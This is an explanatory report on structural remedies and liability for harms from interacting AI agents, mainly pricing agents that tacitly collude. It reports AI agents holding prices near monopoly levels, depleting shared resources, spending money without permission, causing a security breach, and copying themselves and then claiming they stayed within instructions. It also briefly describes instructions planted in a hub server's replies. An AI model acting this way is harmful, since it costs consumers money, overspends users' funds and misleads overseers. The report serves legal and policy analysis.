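# Structural remedies when harmful AI behavior has no identifiable wrongdoer

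## What a structural remedy is and when it is proposed

A structural remedy is a measure that changes who takes part in a market or system, how similar the participants are, or how they may interact. It requires no finding that anyone did wrong. Competition authorities have long used such measures in markets with few sellers. Lawyers and AI safety researchers now also propose them for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Firms increasingly let such software set prices, and agents can do harm together even when each one works as designed and breaks no rule.

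### Four shops and no culprit

Four shops in a hypothetical town sell nearly the same product. Each buys it for 1.00 and lets an AI agent set the selling price, and each agent runs on a model from a different company. Every owner gives the same lawful instruction to earn as much profit as possible over the long run. The agents cannot exchange messages. Each receives only the recent prices of all four shops and its own sales and profit. The numbers come from a simulated market that Lee (2026) built for an experiment with language models in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In that market, the competitive benchmark is 1.33. Economists call this the Nash price, at which no shop gains by changing its own price alone. A single owner of all four shops would charge 2.05.

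Suppose the agents start with high prices, lower them for a few rounds and settle close to 2.05. Shoppers now pay about 50% more than they would under competition, and each shop earns 0.20 a round instead of 0.08. A shop that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs would earn 0.34 and push each rival back down to 0.08. But its rivals would see the cut in the next round and could lower their own prices, and then every shop would earn less, so prices stay where they are. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. It is not the usual outcome, since only 3 of Lee's 20 runs with four different models ended near monopoly profit, while 10 ended near the competitive level.

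A prosecutor in the United States would first need to show an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. American courts hold that rivals who merely watch and match each other's prices have not made an agreement. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) explains that judges will infer a hidden agreement only from further circumstances, known as plus factors: an invitation to collude, messages between competitors, an exchange of information, or acts against a firm's own interest. None of these is present among the four shops. Parallel prices alone prove little, since a rise in wholesale costs would also move all four prices together.

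European law reaches the same result. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but Beneke and Mackenrodt (2020), in *Remedies for algorithmic tacit collusion*, point out that a concerted practice still requires some contact between the firms, conduct that follows from it, and a causal link between the two. In the Eturas case, the operator of a booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts, and the European Court of Justice allowed a presumption that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Nobody sent a message in the case of the four shops, so that presumption would not apply to them.

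The prosecutor might try to prove intent instead. The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair methods of competition by a single firm, brought a claim over an Amazon pricing algorithm called Project Nessie, and the claim survived a motion to dismiss. But Sethi reads the ruling as allowing such claims only where the agency shows an anticompetitive purpose, and the shop owners had only the ordinary aim of making a profit. Looking for a purpose inside the software is no easier. The law scholar Stefan Thomas warns that enforcement which depends on the inner life and conduct of human beings may collapse when authorities apply it to independent AI systems.

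The remaining possibility is carelessness, but a negligence case needs a precaution that a careful owner or developer would have taken and this one did not. The obvious precaution is testing the agent before use, but an agent tested alone does what a good pricing tool should do, and the high price appears only when the four agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, make the general point that such failures "do not decompose across individual agents". Beneke and Mackenrodt are less sure that firms are helpless. Vendors advertise that their pricing software avoids price wars, and a shop is well placed to monitor prices in its own market. Evidence of that kind might support a negligence claim, but there is none in the case of the four shops as described.

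Even if a case succeeded, the court would find it hard to write the order. In 1988 a US appeals court asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors are likely to react. Another said that oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, "represents a condition, not a 'method'". Sethi thinks this reasoning fails for software, because experts can run a pricing algorithm in a simulated market and see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. A court can then forbid that design without fixing any price. If Sethi is right, existing law covers the four shops after all, and the case for structural remedies in pricing is much weaker.

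### What the terms cover

The high price in the four shops is an emergent harm, meaning one that arises from the interaction of several systems or firms, none of which would have caused it alone. The prosecutor was attempting conduct-based enforcement, which must show that an identified party broke a rule, by agreement, intent, negligence or a prohibited act. A structural remedy does not require identifying such a party. Beneke and Mackenrodt give the reasoning for divestiture, the compulsory sale of part of a business to create an independent competitor. The sale changes the market structure that causes the behaviour, so the authority need not attribute the behaviour to any one firm. A few authorities already have such powers. Britain's can impose remedies on a whole market after an investigation, even if no one has broken the law. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026), a note in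 the *NYU Law Review*, argues for analysing pricing algorithms by their structural characteristics, because the existing framework for collusion assumes human behaviour.

In competition law, "structural" often means divestiture and little else, and a rule about how firms may announce prices counts as "behavioural". Under European law, the Commission may impose a structural remedy after an infringement only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if the behavioural one would burden the firm more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws the category more broadly. It groups together changes to the rules of interaction, the flow of information and the make-up of an industry, because all of them act on the conditions for collusion beforehand, while sanctions act on a culprit afterwards. The broader sense suits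 AI better because much of the structure in which agents operate consists of protocols and data feeds, which a regulator limited to ordering divestitures would not address.

### Three levers

One structural remedy is to change the number and size of providers. Idowu and colleagues give the example of French mobile telephony, where three operators had for years avoided offering cheap plans that would cut into their own sales. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012, the three responded by launching low-cost brands of their own.

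The usual measure for this lever is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, with shares in percent. Four equal firms give

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500.

If one firm has 70 percent and three have 10 percent each, the result is

70² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 4,900 + 300 = 5,200,

about the same as for two equal firms (5,000). A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), treats markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With *n* equal firms the index is 10,000 divided by *n*, so a market needs at least six firms to get below 1,800. Four shops are highly concentrated however evenly they divide the town.

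The index has limits that matter for AI. It depends on whose shares one counts. If all four shops rented their agents from a single company, the index would still be 2,500 for shops but 10,000 for suppliers of pricing software. A regulator who looks only at the shops will not notice this provider concentration, the dependence of many users on a few suppliers of models or infrastructure. The index is also in tension with the theory of collusion. Equal shares lower the index, but Beneke and Mackenrodt regard it as largely settled that asymmetries between firms, such as different costs, make tacit collusion harder, and they consider the effect of the number of competitors unclear. A divestiture that turned one large and three small firms into four identical ones would more than halve the index but might make it easier for their agents to find a common price.

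Another possible remedy is to require participants in a marketplace to use a variety of models. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace for energy or insurance in which software agents shop on behalf of households. When one seller trims its price, a large number of agents switch to it at once. The overwhelmed seller then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one. The more alike the agents are, the larger these swings should be. Algorithmic monoculture is the condition in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. It also brings the risk of correlated error, where different systems are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Reid and colleagues list diversification among the controls for agents on open networks, and call those controls necessary but not sufficient. The four shops are evidence that diversification is not sufficient,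 since they already used four different models.

The remaining option is to change the rules and the network of interaction. Container shipping companies used to publish non-binding future price increases, and the European Commission concluded that they were signalling to one another. According to Idowu and colleagues, the Commission levied no fine but made the companies stop the announcements, which left each less certain of what the others would do. For the four shops, a comparable rule might let agents change prices only once a day, or deny them a live feed of rivals' prices. Restricting price information also has a drawback, because shoppers use the same posted prices as competitors. When petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard were sued over what they admitted was "cooperative" pricing, they asked the court whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices.

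Rules of this kind can also determine who deals with whom. The pattern of who can exchange messages, trades or data is the interaction topology, and an agent or firm with far more connections than most others is a hub. For example, a popular server that supplies market data to agents at dozens of companies is a hub. If an attacker plants instructions in its replies, those instructions reach all of those companies within hours. A rule that limited a hub's connections, or required agents to check what came through them, would regulate the network without changing the number of firms or the variety of models.

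### Three situations that look alike

People speak of harm without a culprit in very different situations. In the case of the four shops, nobody did anything wrong. A complete record of every price and every line of the agents' output would show only lawful conduct, so better investigation would not help. The options are to change the structure, change the law or accept the price.

In other cases, somebody did wrong but nobody can find out who. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from Company X that hands part of a task to an agent from Company Y, which in turn calls one from Company Z. Software picks this combination while the task is running, so no person chose it, and usually no log shows what passed at each handoff. If one of the three agents was defective, the victim cannot prove which. Srinivasan proposes to create the missing evidence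 by requiring logs at every handoff and an identity standard that ties each agent to its developer. Conduct-based enforcement could then work, whereas breaking up Company X would not supply that evidence. Srinivasan's argument also covers harms that come from the combination even though no single agent failed. In those cases, a court with a perfect log could see what happened but would still find no wrongdoer, as with the four shops.

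Other harms arise from small contributions by many parties. Suppose a reservoir refills by 100 units a day and 50 irrigation agents each draw 3, so that the total is 150 and the reservoir runs dry. Without any one of the agents the total would still be 147, so no single user's draw was necessary for the shortage, even though all 50 users can be identified. Reid and colleagues cite simulations of fisheries, pastures and pollution in which language models with neutral instructions quickly used up the common resource in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. In the reservoir example, a quota of 2 units each would solve the problem, and a user who kept drawing 3 would then be breaking a rule. Structural remedies often create a new duty like this one, and breaching it is ordinary misconduct.

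Strict liability and compensation funds also do not require anyone to be at fault, but they are not structural remedies. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, and a compensation fund pays victims out of a levy on an industry. Either could reimburse the shops' customers. But the town would still have the same four shops, models and price feed, and next month's price would be just as high unless the owners had to pay enough that they chose to change something themselves.

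### Where evidence could come from

Court records and legal argument can establish which cases conduct-based enforcement cannot reach, and so whether there is a gap for structural remedies to fill. They are a poor guide to how prices would change after a remedy. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether a fifth seller makes a high price harder to sustain, but someone still has to compare those assumptions with a real market. In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can change one thing, such as the mix of AI models, and hold everything else fixed. This gives good evidence of cause, but the market is artificial and the AI models go out of date within months.

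Field data are more realistic because they involve real customers and real money. The best come from natural experiments, in which economists estimate the effect of a real change, such as a new law, by comparison with times or places it did not affect. But the pricing software in those markets was mostly simpler than today's agents, and other things changed in the same years. The history of break-ups and of official oversight of critical suppliers provides evidence on whether authorities can carry out such measures, how long they take and what they cost. There are few cases, though, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had been left whole.

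## Legal argument and court record: can a responsible party be found?

Legal scholars disagree about how often harm from AI agents lacks a responsible party. Some argue that no one is responsible once enough companies and agents take part. Others reply that courts can trace responsibility to people if they have the right evidence, or that legislators can make someone pay without tracing it. The lawsuits over pricing software are the closest thing to a test so far.

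### Many hands

One company may train the model behind an AI agent, another may build the agent, and a third may deploy it with tools from elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so divided that nobody sees the whole risk or is accountable for it.

Gardhouse and colleagues use the European Union's AI Act as their case study. The Act gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers. A deployer has to manage risks largely using what companies further up the chain disclose. If the disclosures come late or lack detail, the deployer lacks the means to perform its duty. When agents from different firms interact, the missing information concerns the whole group, and no single firm could collect it. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central body, such as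 the EU's AI Office, pool the reports the Act already requires. This might help a regulator notice a harm sooner, but it would not determine who should pay. Individuals also have no right to sue under the Act, so victims would need to rely on some other law.

Having many agents involved does not by itself make it hard to know whom to pursue. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents jointly caused a security breach outside the company. Because OpenAI had deployed all of them, a victim would know to pursue the company without working out which agent did what.

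A responsible party is harder to find when agents from several companies choose one another. In American product liability law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a defective finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design. The natural defendant is the company that assembled the product. Srinivasan points out that this component-parts doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. Suppose Company X's travel agent program selects a booking agent from Company Y, and that agent selects a payment agent from Company Z. Y's agent quotes prices without tax, but Z's agent is designed for prices that include it, so the payment falls short and the traveller loses the room. Both agents worked as documented. X is the closest to an assembler, but nobody at X picked these parts or knew that they would be used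 together.

The rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work is similarly hard to apply, because it requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, at least bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the victim must still prove the rest of the case, and the statute does not specify how X, Y and Z should divide the damages.

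Srinivasan suggests three ways to fill that gap: let the victim recover the full loss from any one of the companies, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. The presumption looks the most practical. X wrote the procedure its agent uses to select other agents, and it could limit the choice to agents it has tested or to those whose makers promise to repay it. The presumption would compensate the traveller and give X a reason to be selective. The traveller would not have to prove which agent failed, but would still have to show that X's agent coordinated the task.

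### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much stronger claim. They set out to prove that, above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among the members of a group of humans and AI agents can meet four basic requirements:

- Attributability: nobody bears responsibility for an outcome on which they had no causal effect.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share of responsibility is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
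- Non-vacuity: at least one member bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 percent.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a doctor might review a model's advice, with the doctor's corrections feeding back into the model. The loop must settle into a single stable state. Each AI agent must act partly as its human supervisor would and partly on its own policy, which draws on private information. The theorem also assumes that members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they have some effect on it.

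Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something outside the range its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the agent's beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs give no information about. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two. The level of autonomy, written Λ, is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

The proof is then short. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can bear responsibility. According to the authors, none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever

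Λ > 1 − 1/*n*,

and completeness then fails. With one human, two agents and Λ = 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3. The total is 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three main examples reaches the point where some responsibility goes unassigned. A hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, and a group of trading agents comes close at 0.621. The theorem does not apply to the third example, an advisory system for elected officials, because it has no feedback loop. Some responsibility goes unassigned only when the trading agents are given more autonomy. These figures were chosen for illustration, not measured in real systems. The paper also applies the formula to 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledges that this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself.

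A critic would reject the foreseeability bound first, because ordinary negligence law has no such cap. Under a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a firm skips a $50,000 precaution against a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so the firm is negligent, and if the accident happens it owes the full $10 million. The foreseeability bound would limit its share to 1 percent of that. Strict liability does not depend on foreseeing the particular accident.

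The limit of 1 − Λ on foresight is also wrong as stated. The probabilities a person assigns to an outcome happening and not happening must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. Yet with Λ = 0.7, the proof caps both at 0.3. The mistake is to assume that someone who does not know an agent's reasoning cannot expect the result. A shop owner may not know what a rival's agent will charge tomorrow and still have good reason to expect high prices over the year.

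Excluding everyone outside the loop is another weak step in the argument. The developer who trained an agent and the manager who switched it on can affect what happens inside the loop, and they are the people a claimant would normally pursue. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility no longer holds if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals.

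The theorem would not cover the four shops in any case, because their owners gave one instruction and then left the agents alone, so the loop contains no human. The paper's advice on design is more useful. If AI agents give advice and humans decide, and nothing goes back to the agents in the same round, it is fairly easy to establish who decided what. A rule requiring this arrangement would change the interaction topology, and it makes sense whether or not the theorem holds.

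### Tracing fault through the software

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, needs refinement rather than an overhaul. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would bring many AI failures under a familiar rule.

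Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for finding the people at fault. Since a court cannot punish software for its intentions, it would examine the human choices that went into the design. The goal that developers built into a system would be evidence of intent, the system's own predictions and risk warnings would be evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safety features would be evidence of how careful they were. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, weight each link by how strongly one influenced the other, and divide the fault among developers, deployers and users.

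For example, a user might ask an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent might create several other agents that copy protected material from websites. The user's request was harmless, and none of the agents can be a defendant. But if the logs contain a warning that the sites were under copyright, a developer who ignored such warnings can hardly claim that the infringement was unforeseeable. If the user deliberately bypassed sound safeguards, the user is mostly at fault.

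This answers much of the many-hands problem well, provided that the logs exist. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly uses the record of an interaction to infer where an agent departed from the task a person had authorised. Like any fault-based rule, Operational Agency compensates victims and deters carelessness only where the evidence identifies somebody at fault.

The search for a responsible person can also end in blaming the wrong one. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Weighted links are meant to prevent this by counting the influence of people who weren't at the scene, though the weights still depend on a court's judgment.

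Mukherjee and Chang accept that nobody is at fault when harm comes from truly unforeseeable emergent behaviour, meaning that neither a reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions gave any warning. The four shops probably could not claim this, because economists have published experiments since 2020 in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. But the owners are not liable merely because the harm was foreseeable, since it is lawful to charge a high price and to expect rivals to do the same. A court that drew the graph would find four owners with an ordinary goal and four agents that predicted one another well, but nobody who had broken a duty. American negligence law also seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses, so the shoppers would struggle to recover their money even if a court found the owners careless.

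### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses an earlier step, establishing which agent did what. Agents can copy themselves, bring in other agents and shut them down again within minutes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions.

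The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. A managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every action would carry a signature traceable to the A-corp. Unlike an ordinary employer, the A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that a subordinate had exceeded its authority.

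Victims would then know whom to sue, but they might not recover much. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. Courts could still reach an owner's personal assets if the A-corp had too little capital or served to hide fraud. Arbel and colleagues argue that making the householder pay more would deter nothing, because the householder could not realistically have prevented the intrusion.

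Liability is meant to deter the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it has reason to avoid acts that would make its A-corp pay damages. A-corps that fail to control their agents should run out of money and disappear. This is plausible for agents with stable goals, but it is a prediction from economic theory, and no A-corps exist yet.

An A-corp isn't needed to identify who acted in the case of the four shops, because everyone already knows which shop charged which price. Agents that respond to financial incentives would also have reason to keep their prices near 2.05, since the high price is lawful and earns more. When two A-corps cause a harm together and neither breaks a rule, an accurate signature on every message identifies the participants but does not make either of them liable.

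### Paying without fault

Strict liability compensates victims without requiring proof of carelessness. It can also deter harm, because whoever has to pay saves money by preventing it. A working group of Singaporean lawyers, convened by the government agency IMDA, has considered how strict liability might work for AI agents. Legislators still have to choose who pays. For the lost hotel room, that could be the developer of the coordinating agent or the business that deployed it.

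In the case of the four shops the payers are obvious, but the harm is hard to measure. Suppose each shop had to refund the difference between its price and the competitive benchmark of 1.33. At a price of 2.05 the refund is 0.72 per item. A shop that earns 0.20 a round on a margin of 1.05 sells about 0.19 items, in the scaled units of the simulated market, so it would refund

0.72 × 0.19 ≈ 0.14

and keep 0.06. This is less than the 0.08 it would earn at the competitive price, so the high price would no longer be worth charging. The trouble is that a court would need to know the competitive price, and outside a simulation nobody can simply look it up. A rule of this kind would in effect be price regulation.

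Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a way to pay for disasters that are too expensive for any one company. If a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, estimated by a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. For example, if the damage were $300 billion and the responsible firm could pay $100 billion, a competitor with 30 percent of the other developers' combined risk score would owe $60 billion.

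Under Friedman's plan, more money would reach the victims, and each company would have a reason to watch the others. Friedman models the plan on the funds through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's debts. Firms may take more risks if their rivals share the bill. Friedman would reduce this risk by making the responsible firm exhaust its own money first, although that could bankrupt a company whose safety work the industry needs.

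Under shared residual liability, the other firms pay only after a court has found one firm liable, so the scheme does not help with harm that nobody wrongfully caused. Friedman acknowledges that the incentives lose their force if courts rarely find a firm liable. The scheme could also make collusion easier. Friedman expects the firms to make safety agreements and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption, so a handful of rivals would have both a reason to monitor one another and permission to coordinate.

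A no-fault compensation fund comes closest to removing the need for a responsible party. The US fund for vaccine injuries is financed by a tax on each dose and pays people with recognised injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A levy on developers or deployers could finance a similar fund for AI agents. Such a fund might also suit small losses, even when it is clear who is responsible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent someone's money without permission, a loss that may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

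With a compensation fund, claimants would still have to show that an AI agent caused their loss. The fund would also do little to deter harm if every firm paid the same levy. Charging riskier firms more would help, but it would require tracing past harms to particular firms, which the fund was supposed to avoid. In the case of the four shops, a levy on sales would raise costs equally for all of them, and their agents would probably pass much of it on to the shoppers the fund was meant to compensate.

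### What the pricing cases reached

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued it for helping competing landlords align their rents. According to the complaint, as Mukherjee and Chang summarise it, landlords gave the company confidential data on signed leases and future occupancy, which the software combined to recommend a rent for each apartment. Landlords who wanted to depart from a recommendation had to give reasons, and disagreements went to RealPage's "pricing advisors". The government therefore did not need a new theory of algorithmic intent, because it had a common vendor, an exchange of private information and pressure to comply, all familiar from human cartels.

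The parties settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when its software sets rents, or train its models on data from active leases. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation first drew attention to the software, adds that the company must remove or redesign features that hold back rent decreases or align competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

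This settlement resembles a structural remedy in the broad sense, because it changes what information flows between competitors without requiring a court to find fault first. But the Justice Department obtained it by alleging an agreement it had a realistic chance of proving, and the department would have had much less leverage without the pooled data. The settlement also leaves open whether a court would have found the arrangement unlawful.

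The federal settlement with RealPage paid renters nothing, so compensation had to come from other claims. In November 2025, a court in Tennessee gave preliminary approval to private settlements in which 27 landlords agreed to pay $141.8 million and stop sharing such data with RealPage. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports a final judgment by consent against another landlord in the summer of 2026.

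The evidence was thinner in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas casino hotels, including ones run by Caesars and MGM, because the hotels all used pricing software from the same company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the guests on 15 August 2025. According to Inside Class Actions (2025), the hotels' contracts with the vendor covered the supply of software, not the price of rooms, and each hotel remained free to ignore the software's recommendations. The trial court had also found no plausible allegation that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, which is the main difference from RealPage.

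The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) sees a gap between this ruling and the Justice Department's tougher position, and expects that other appeals courts may disagree with the Ninth Circuit. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in force in the western states but does not endorse it.

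California has gone further by statute. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business to adopt the price the algorithm recommends, and a claimant can prove coercion without proving an agreement between competitors. The statute also makes claims under California's main antitrust law harder to dismiss early on, because a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

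If the four shops were in California, the result would depend on how they obtained their prices. If they sent private sales data to one vendor that used it to guide all four, the case would resemble RealPage. If they just licensed the same program and could ignore its recommended prices, the Ninth Circuit's ruling would protect them from a federal claim. AB 325 would then help the shoppers only if they could show an agreement or coercion, though their complaint would be more likely to survive an early motion to dismiss.

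The shops in the original example used four different models and shared no private data, so there is no common algorithm for AB 325 to cover and no vendor to sue. Neither RealPage nor *Cendyn* involved separate algorithms that had each learned to keep prices high. Sethi's proposal to prohibit software that rewards high prices and punishes low ones might apply to the shops, but no court in these cases has adopted it. Otherwise, California would need a new prohibition or an authority with the power to change the market without proving an infringement.

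## Formal models of concentration, diversity and networks

An authority that could change a market without proving an infringement would still have to choose what to change. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the effects of adding sellers, diversifying their software and rearranging the network that connects them. Several of their results count against seemingly obvious remedies.

### How many sellers it takes to break a high price

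Suppose *n* firms sell the same product and buyers always choose the lowest price. Firms tied for the lowest price split the buyers equally. Every firm charges the monopoly price until one of them undercuts it, and then they all sell at cost forever. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) uses this kind of price war as its introductory example of a threat.

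Suppose a market yields a monopoly profit of 100 a round. If four firms all charge the monopoly price, each earns 25. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every buyer and earns almost 100, but only once, because the price war that follows wipes out its profit. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Earning 25 a round forever is worth 25/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.8 this is 125, so keeping the price high is more profitable than undercutting. With six firms, each share is only about 17 a round, worth 83 today, so undercutting is more profitable and the high price collapses.

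For any number of firms and any monopoly profit π, the high price can last only if

(π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. This is the simplest argument for adding sellers. With more of them, each gets a smaller share of the monopoly profit and so has less to lose from a price war.

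The condition is much less reassuring for software that changes prices often. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm that sets its price once a year has a discount factor of about 0.95, and collusion fails with more than 21 firms. If prices change daily, the discount factor is about 0.9999, and collusion fails only with more than roughly 7,500 firms. No authority could create that many competitors, so in this model limiting how often prices change would do more to prevent collusion than adding a few firms. Real firms are less patient than the interest rate suggests, since a product may go out of date or a manager may want results this quarter.

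The four shops from the opening example need less patience than the formula implies. Their products differ slightly, so a shop that cuts its price does not win every customer. It would earn 0.34 for one round instead of 0.20, and then 0.08 a round if its rivals returned to competitive prices. That threat deters the cut at any discount factor above

(0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54,

compared with 0.75 for four sellers of identical goods.

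Meeting the condition means only that collusion can last. Sellers who are just as patient could instead settle on the competitive price or any price in between, and the model does not explain how they would come to share a strategy.

### High prices without a threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even when no seller's algorithm contains a threat. Banning algorithms that punish price cuts would therefore not rule out collusion.

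Their model has two sellers with no production costs and a buyer who pays at most 1 and takes the cheaper offer. The monopoly price is therefore 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival. The other draws its price at random from a fixed distribution and ignores everything its rival does, so it cannot punish a price cut.

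Suppose this fixed seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the learning seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The algorithm settles near the best price, 0.5, which earns 0.25. The fixed seller then makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, the sum of the two profits, although the competitive price is almost zero.

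The fixed seller can do even better by choosing a distribution that lets the learning seller earn about the same at any price from roughly 0.37 upwards, then adjusting it slightly to make the highest price the most attractive. Each seller then earns about 1/e, or 0.37, and the buyer pays about 2/e, or 0.74. The 0.74 figure comes from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices, while the proof guarantees only a small constant fraction of the monopoly price. If the learning seller uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the fixed seller can choose a distribution such that neither seller can gain by switching to any other algorithm.

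The high price depends on the sellers behaving differently from each other. If both use common no-regret learning methods, their prices fall to the competitive level, but the proof allows this to take astronomically long even with 20 possible prices.

The 1 − 1/*n* condition does not apply here, since it concerns only collusion sustained by a threat. A regulator therefore cannot use it to predict how a third or fourth seller would affect such a market. Sethi's proposal that courts prohibit software that rewards high prices and punishes low ones would also miss a seller that draws its prices from a fixed distribution, because that seller does neither.

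Restricting information has a theoretical problem too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise new laws in California and New York for trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that in some games a broad class of learning algorithms inevitably generates information valuable to the players, even if each algorithm receives only its own payoffs. They conclude that a ban on all such information is a ban on learning to compete. But the proof constructs particular games, and the paper cites models of price competition in which similar algorithms reach the competitive outcome. The result is a reason to doubt a total ban on implicit information, but a much weaker reason to doubt a rule against sharing rivals' private data, like the one in the RealPage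 settlement.

### One independent seller among AI agents

Collina and colleagues ask what happens when most sellers use AI agents and a few people still set prices themselves. The agents start from strategies that no seller could improve on alone, possibly with prices at the monopoly level. One person then stops using an agent and follows a no-regret strategy instead. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the market price falls to roughly

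(1 + ln *N*)/*N*

as a fraction of the monopoly price, where *N* is the number of sellers. This gives about 0.85 for two sellers, 0.60 for four, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred.

The sellers' profits add up to at most 1, so a seller in the lower half can earn at most about 2/*N*. It had no incentive to abandon its agent, so it cannot earn more than that by switching. But if the market price stayed high, a no-regret seller would learn to undercut it and earn a lot. The price must therefore fall.

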